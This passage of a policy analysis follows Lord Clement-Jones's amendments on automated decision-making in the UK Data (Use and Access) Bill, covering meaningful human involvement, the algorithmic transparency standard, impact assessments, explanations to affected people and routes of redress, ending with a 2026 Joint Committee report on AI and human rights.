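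Uber's reviewers were in much the same position as the hurried recruiter. The court reached its result under the EU's Article 22, which refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing and does not mention meaningful involvement. This supports the ministers' view that token human involvement never took a decision outside the old law, but it also suggests that adding "meaningful" to the statute changed less than they implied. The court also considered the reviewers' qualifications, which fits well with Amendment 110.

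Colville worried that a British minister could declare by regulations that involvement like this was sufficient, and so deny British workers a protection that European workers have. He had added his name to Camrose's Amendment 115A, one of two that would have deleted the Article 22D powers from the Bill. Camrose spoke of "mission creep and micromanagement" and preferred to leave the question to organisations and, in disputes, the courts. Nine months earlier he had defended wider powers as a way to keep up with technology. Jones now made that argument against him, and added that ministers would have to act rationally, consult the Information Commissioner and consider the effect on people's rights.

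Clement-Jones instead proposed Amendment 123, which would have required guidance on the disputed terms within six months of Royal Assent, with the ICO taking the lead. Jones called it unnecessary because ministers could use their powers to describe what was meaningful. When Clement-Jones objected that he was trying to take that job away from ministers, she said that the Secretary of State "does not define meaningful human involvement" and that it was best done case by case. He called this "slightly splitting hairs" and pointed to the wording of the power. He had the better argument, because the Act allows ministers to decide which cases meet the term even though it does not oblige them to define it.

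### From amendments to a code of practice

At Report stage, Clement-Jones's Amendment 36 would have required the Secretary of State to define human involvement with the ICO. Camrose still preferred the binary rule to Amendments 28 and 29, but he was "certainly more supportive" of Amendment 36 because the rule depended so heavily on what that phrase meant.

Vallance replied that the point at which involvement becomes meaningful depends on the context. He endorsed the ICO's existing guidance and gave a more reassuring example of how ministers might use Article 22D: they could set a deadline for human intervention if organisations were too slow to provide it. None of the three amendments is in the Act.

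Clement-Jones instead obtained a promise of an ICO code of practice, and he said he would want to discuss the definition of meaningful human involvement as part of that work. Vallance told peers that both Houses would have to approve the regulations requiring the code.

The government has kept the main promise. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that regulations requiring the ICO to prepare the code came into force on 12 May 2026. But UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) lists them under the "made negative" procedure, which means they take effect without a vote unless either House rejects them. Peers therefore had less say than Vallance had told them to expect.

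The code will take longer, and in June 2026 the ICO listed it as work for 2026/27. Meanwhile, the ICO has drafted new guidance that will inform the code, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It published the draft on 31 March 2026, nearly two months after the new articles took effect. Amendment 123 would have required guidance by 19 December 2025. In its *AI and recruitment* note, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026.

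Under the draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where she can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

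She should do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and neither is having helped to design the system. The organisation should keep a record of how she was involved.

This contains nearly everything in Amendment 110 and also covers a qualified reviewer who does not examine the case. The recruiter who confirms rejections in seconds is not meaningfully involved, whatever her training. The draft does not extend the safeguards to predominantly automated decisions. The ICO could not do that through guidance, because the Act limits the safeguards to decisions without meaningful human involvement.

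Jones and Vallance can point to the draft guidance as evidence that the Bill did not need a competence test. Clement-Jones can answer that the ICO had asked for competent and active reviewers since 2019, and that employers were still passing off rubber-stamping as human judgment. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft, also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A clause in the Act would have influenced organisations more than guidance, although an applicant could not have learned from it what the recruiter did with her form.

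Ministers do not appear to have used their Article 22D powers yet. The May 2026 regulations were made under section 124A of the Data Protection Act 2018, which concerns codes of practice, and do not affect the definition of meaningful human involvement. If ministers did make regulations on what counts, those regulations would override the ICO's criteria, which are only its interpretation of the Act.

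## What did he want people to be told, and how could they enforce their rights?

Apart from the duty to give information, the safeguards in Article 22C depend on somebody asking for them. A job applicant who does not know that software rejected her has no reason to ask for human intervention. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, Clement-Jones said at Report stage in January 2025 that people might not be notified about ADM, "making it difficult to exercise their rights".

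He overstated the problem if he meant that organisations had no duty to tell people. But that duty does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, and it depends on organisations classifying their own decisions correctly. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with had failed to do so. A published list of systems would let people find out about a tool in both cases, however its owner had classified it.

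### Putting the transparency standard into law

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a government template for public bodies to publish which algorithmic tools they use, why they use them and how the tools work. Two government units, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, launched it in November 2021. The Centre had recommended making transparency mandatory for public bodies whose algorithms supported "significant decisions affecting individuals", but the standard was voluntary at first.

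Amendment 74 to the DPDI Bill would have given it legal force. Ministers would have had to make regulations requiring departments, other public authorities and anyone exercising a public function to publish records of tools that process personal data. The regulations could have included exemptions, for example for criminal investigations and national security. Viscount Colville later told peers that Baroness Jones had tabled this amendment, but the House of Lords' *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Third Marshalled List of Amendments* lists Clement-Jones first and her second, and he moved the amendment on 27 March 2024.

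He also offered softer versions. Under Amendment 75, a minister could have kept delaying the regulations by explaining the reasons to Parliament every six months. Amendment 77 would have made the standard compulsory for departments and allowed such delays only for other public bodies.

According to Parallel Parliament, Camrose replied that the government was already making the ATRS a requirement for departments and would extend it to the wider public sector, with "increasing degrees of mandation". He thought a law made too early would be hard to adapt. That objection had limited force, since the amendment referred to a standard that the government published and could revise. Clement-Jones said the plan sounded like "gradually turning the screw" and asked who would turn it, because he could see no clear way of making departments comply.

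He also asked Camrose whether the ATRS gave people more rights than Article 22. Camrose said that a record did not itself give people rights, but made it easier for them to understand the rights they had. Camrose was right, and his answer shows the limits of the ATRS, because someone can read a record describing a system without learning that an official used it on them.

Lord Kamall, a former health minister, also warned about disclosure that nobody can read. He had once asked his department for the algorithm behind a medicines pricing scheme and received 100 pages. Clement-Jones agreed that ordinary citizens needed something much simpler.

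### Assessing harm before using a system

Alongside a duty to minimise harm, Amendment 76 would have required public authorities to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using or buying an automated decision system. This assessment is a documented check of the system's likely harms. Clement-Jones took the term from Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which he said requires such assessments for all public sector automated decision systems.

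The authority would have had to:

- describe the system in detail and assess its benefits and risks;
- explain what it had done to reduce those risks;
- obtain independent scrutiny of the system's accuracy and of the assessment itself;
- publish the assessment in an accessible form, and update it when the system changed.

The amendment covered partly automated systems, so an authority could not have avoided it by adding a human reviewer. It also covered private contractors carrying out public functions.

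Its definitions were very wide, though, and a workable law would have needed a threshold for when the duty applied. A "system" included any formula that used computation to aid a human decision affecting someone's welfare or rights, which could include a housing officer's spreadsheet for adding up priority points. The duty also extended to private organisations "when using data collected or held by a public authority", so a bank that fed Land Registry sale prices into its mortgage software might have had to publish an assessment.

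Camrose did not discuss these details. He said that the government expected regulators to apply the five principles in its AI White Paper, including fairness and transparency, and that existing data protection law still applied. Clement-Jones called this "the St Augustine approach to regulation", meaning ministers wanted regulation but not yet.

Colville told peers in December 2024 that Canada's own government had disclosed only 21 automated decision-making models by May 2024 while using more than 300, according to a research organisation he called the Starling Centre. Canada's disclosure requirement was not statutory, so the figures support Clement-Jones's wish to legislate. They also suggest that departments may neglect such duties unless someone checks on them, and Amendment 76 named no body to do so.

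### The Private Member's Bill and the new amendments

Clement-Jones brought these ideas together in a Private Member's Bill, which a member introduces without government backing. His Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill would have required public authorities to complete impact assessments and adopt transparency standards. The Lords debated it on 13 December 2024. By his account, the government answered that the ATRS and the GDPR already dealt with the problem. He found this hard to accept from ministers who were "intent on watering down" Article 22 in their own Bill. His Bill did not become law.

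The following Monday, he put much the same proposals to the Grand Committee as amendments to the DUA Bill (debate republished by Parallel Parliament). Amendment 120 would have required an impact assessment before a public authority deployed a system, and Amendment 121 would have made the ATRS compulsory. Amendment 122 would have created a public register of every ADM system public authorities used, with information on human oversight. It would also have given people affected by a decision the right to "a meaningful and personalised explanation" of how the system reached it.

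Amendment 109 would have extended the existing data protection impact assessments by requiring organisations to consider harm to groups and to society, consult the people affected and publish the results. Jones said the government did not want to impose "even more rigorous requirements", such as considering environmental effects. This addressed the widest part of the amendment, but she gave no separate reason for keeping the assessments unpublished.

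Most of his proposals would have applied only to the public sector, so they would not have helped a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software. The main exception was Amendment 123C, which drew on work by the Institute for the Future of Work and aimed to make employers assess and monitor how automation affected their workers. Jones replied that employment law was a better place for such rules than data protection law.

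### Eight records and a benefits model

Colville supplied most of the evidence in that debate. The 16 largest ministerial departments and HMRC, the tax authority, were due to publish their first ATRS records by the end of July 2024. By mid-December, he said, only eight records had appeared. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had learned from freedom of information requests and tip-offs from people affected that the government was using ADM in at least 74 areas.

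The two figures measure slightly different things. A record describes one tool, while the charity counted areas of use, and the July deadline applied only to the largest departments. But the charity could count only what it had uncovered. Even a generous allowance for these differences leaves many systems unexplained.

Colville's main example was a machine learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to analyse all applications for advances on universal credit, the main working-age benefit. People can apply for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and they repay it later. When the department checked who was most likely to be wrongly referred, it found disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, marital status and disability. It still maintained that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination".

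A disparity does not prove unlawful discrimination, and a claim referred for review may still be approved. But the department had published too little for outsiders to test its assurance, and Colville said it had also been unable to reassure the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending. The case also shows why disclosure matters independently of Article 22C. If an official properly reviews each referral, the claimant has no right to the ADM safeguards, even if a flaw in the model led to her referral.

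### "Already mandatory"

Jones told the Committee that the ATRS was already mandatory for departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies at some distance from ministers). Spending controls supported the policy by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before they received money for a relevant tool. She hoped to publish "a significant number" of new records soon.

This was a better answer than Camrose had given, because it explained who would make departments comply. However, controls on new spending have less effect on tools that a department has already paid for, and a commitment to publish doesn't guarantee publication. The mandate also covered fewer organisations than Amendment 121, which applied to public authorities generally. A later government could drop the mandate without asking Parliament. Clement-Jones added at Report stage that it lacked "statutory backing" and might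 not produce consistent results.

The promised records came out in December. Baroness Freeman, a crossbench peer who had been responsible for algorithmic tools that support decisions, read them and told the House in January that they were "demonstrably not fit for purpose". She gave two examples:

- The record for Find Exporters, a Department for Business and Trade tool, named the methods used to test it, including Brier scoring, which measures how close predicted probabilities come to what happens. It gave no results. It linked to a page that she could not open.
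- The record for a trial of object detection software in Cambridgeshire gave only the supplier's own figure, an average precision of 43.5 per cent in a "testing environment".

The second figure is for average precision, which combines how many objects a system finds with how many of its detections are correct. It does not mean that the software was wrong more than half the time, but a member of the public could easily misread it, which supports Freeman's point. Two records are a small sample, and neither obviously concerns life-changing decisions about individuals. Still, they show that a department can publish a record without revealing whether its tool works.

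Clement-Jones said at Report stage that a statutory ATRS was still necessary, but he did not propose one again. His Amendment 34 would instead have required public authorities to publish each system's purpose, the data it used and the steps taken to reduce its risks. Freeman's Amendment 35, which Clement-Jones signed, would also have required them to publish how each system performed in practice, with regular updates. This would have improved his version considerably, because a public body could have complied with Amendment 34 by accurately describing a system that worked badly. The Act contains neither amendment.

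### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Lord Lucas's Amendment 115, which Clement-Jones signed, would have required automated systems to explain their decisions to the people affected. Friends of Lucas's daughter had received hundreds of job rejections without explanation. He said employers lacked the time to write to everyone, but an automated system could do it.

Lucas assumed that a machine "which is any good" knows why it reached its decision. Many machine learning systems cannot reliably explain their own reasoning, so the proposal would have been harder to carry out than he suggested. This might have been an advantage for Clement-Jones, because a public body that had to give people a meaningful explanation would have had reason to avoid systems it could not explain.

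Jones said existing law already achieved the purpose of these amendments, because organisations had to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lord Holmes asked whether she regarded notification as the same as a personalised response. She said that was her understanding, and that everyone affected would receive their own notification "rather than it just being on a website".

This went further than the law, under which a general notice can be enough. Even an individual notice could state only that software made the decision and how that software generally works, without telling a rejected applicant what counted against her. Clement-Jones had good reason to complain at Report that the Bill still lacked clear requirements for personalised explanations.

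### Subject access requests

Someone who receives no useful explanation of a decision can make a subject access request and look for the reason in their own data. The DPDI Bill would have made it easier for organisations to refuse such requests, and Clement-Jones questioned how much of the bill's financial benefit came from that change.

In March 2024 he told the Committee that the government's impact assessment put compliance savings on subject access requests at £153 million. That is about 52 per cent of the total claimed for the Bill. Yet Camrose had earlier given a figure of 1 per cent. Clement-Jones asked him to clarify this in writing, and Jones, then in opposition, wanted the answer on the record. Camrose did not address it in his reply.

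Both percentages could be right if they describe different things. For example, organisations might save 1 per cent of what they spend on handling requests, and that might still be half of the Bill's total savings. But if the £153 million figure was correct, much of the promised benefit to business depended on people finding it harder to see their data, even though the Bill gave them more reason to check it.

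Labour did not revive the change to the grounds for refusal. Its own Bill entitled people only to what an organisation could find through "a reasonable and proportionate search". Clement-Jones opposed the clause, saying it lowered the standard of protection. He also tabled Amendment 107, seeking guidance on the phrase within six months. Jones answered that the clause reflected existing case law and ICO guidance and would not change what organisations had to do. If Jones was right, people lost little, although they still had no clear way to tell whether a search had been thorough enough.

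### Notice that data will train an AI system

Clement-Jones supported Colville's attempt to narrow another exemption, in Clause 77. Under the UK GDPR, organisations generally have to tell people when reusing their data for a new purpose. The clause exempted them if the new purpose was scientific research and telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The number of people involved was one factor in judging whether the effort was disproportionate.

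Colville feared that large AI developers would call model training research and then argue that they had too many people to notify. His amendments would have removed the number of people from the test. They would also have stopped a developer from relying on difficulties it had created itself, for instance by deleting the details that identified people. Clement-Jones added that personal data was often hard to retrieve from AI systems, mainly because developers had not prioritised transparency and only secondarily because of technical limits.

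Jones replied that the new exemption applied only to data collected directly from the person, so developers could not use it for material gathered from websites. A separate, older exemption covered data from other sources, but she said that organisations could not rely on it "just because of how much data they are processing". Colville took some comfort from this and withdrew his lead amendment. Her assurance dealt with his main worry about web scraping. It did less for the customers of a company that collects their data itself and later wants to train a model on it, because the number of customers still counts in the company's favour. (Clement-Jones also took part in the separate dispute over the use of copyright works to train AI.)

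### Courts or tribunals

Suppose the woman whose loan application was refused learns that software made the decision, asks for human intervention and gets no reply. She can complain to the ICO. If she wants compensation from the lender, she has to go to court, but some disputes involving the ICO belong in a tribunal. Clement-Jones said people often could not tell where to go, and that judges had criticised the confusion. He cited two cases, *Killock and Veale* and *Delo*, in which he said the Information Commissioner had taken contradictory positions at different levels of the justice system.

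His Amendment 108 and a series of related amendments would have moved all data protection cases to tribunals. Amendment 151 would have created a right to appeal to a tribunal on the merits of the Commissioner's decisions. He said that tribunals charge no fees and that people can present their own cases.

Camrose thought that courts provided more rigorous legal analysis and that a new right of appeal would encourage vexatious challenges. He also objected that the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, would take over the making of tribunal rules from an independent committee. Vallance agreed on that point, in an exchange also recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*. He defended the existing "blend" of courts and tribunals, because compensation claims can harm organisations' finances and reputations and so need strict rules of evidence. He added that moving cases already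 under way could cause more confusion.

Clement-Jones called the system "an absolute mishmash" and wanted to simplify it. His argument on the rule-making power was weaker, because simplifying the system did not require that power. Vallance also had a reasonable case for keeping disputed compensation claims in court.

Clement-Jones had a much better argument on appeals, however. Vallance said people could already challenge the merits of the Commissioner's decisions through judicial review. But judicial review generally tests whether a public body acted lawfully, and a decision can be lawful and still wrong. Camrose had just described it more accurately, as a remedy for "legal error or improper exercise of discretion". Judicial review is also expensive, and Clement-Jones found it "quite breathtaking" that ministers expected ordinary people to use it. He asked the government at least to review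 the division between courts and tribunals, and withdrew Amendment 108.

### The Joint Committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, reached similar conclusions about knowledge and redress in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It found that people are often unaware that an organisation is using AI in a way that affects them, and that it may be unclear why a system produced its result. It described the law as "patchy and confused", with gaps that leave some people without redress. Its examples included systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

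Clement-Jones does not sit on the committee, so its findings support his diagnosis better than his campaigning allies' statements do. But the findings don't show that the DUA Act caused the problem. The inquiry began in July 2025, seven months before Articles 22A to 22D took effect, and covered AI in general, including deepfakes and facial recognition.

The committee also proposes a different remedy from his amendments: a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, whereas Clement-Jones's proposals placed most duties on those organisations. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, described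 the purpose much as Clement-Jones had. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he said that people should "know when AI is being used in the decisions that affect you".

The government's response was due by 14 November 2026. On 1 December, the signatories of Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that ministers had still not published it. They included Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the Public Law Project, all of which Clement-Jones had named two years earlier as opponents of the ADM clause. The signatories also asked the government to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The UK had signed the convention in September 2024, and Clement-Jones had relied on it that December when he argued for workplace impact assessments.
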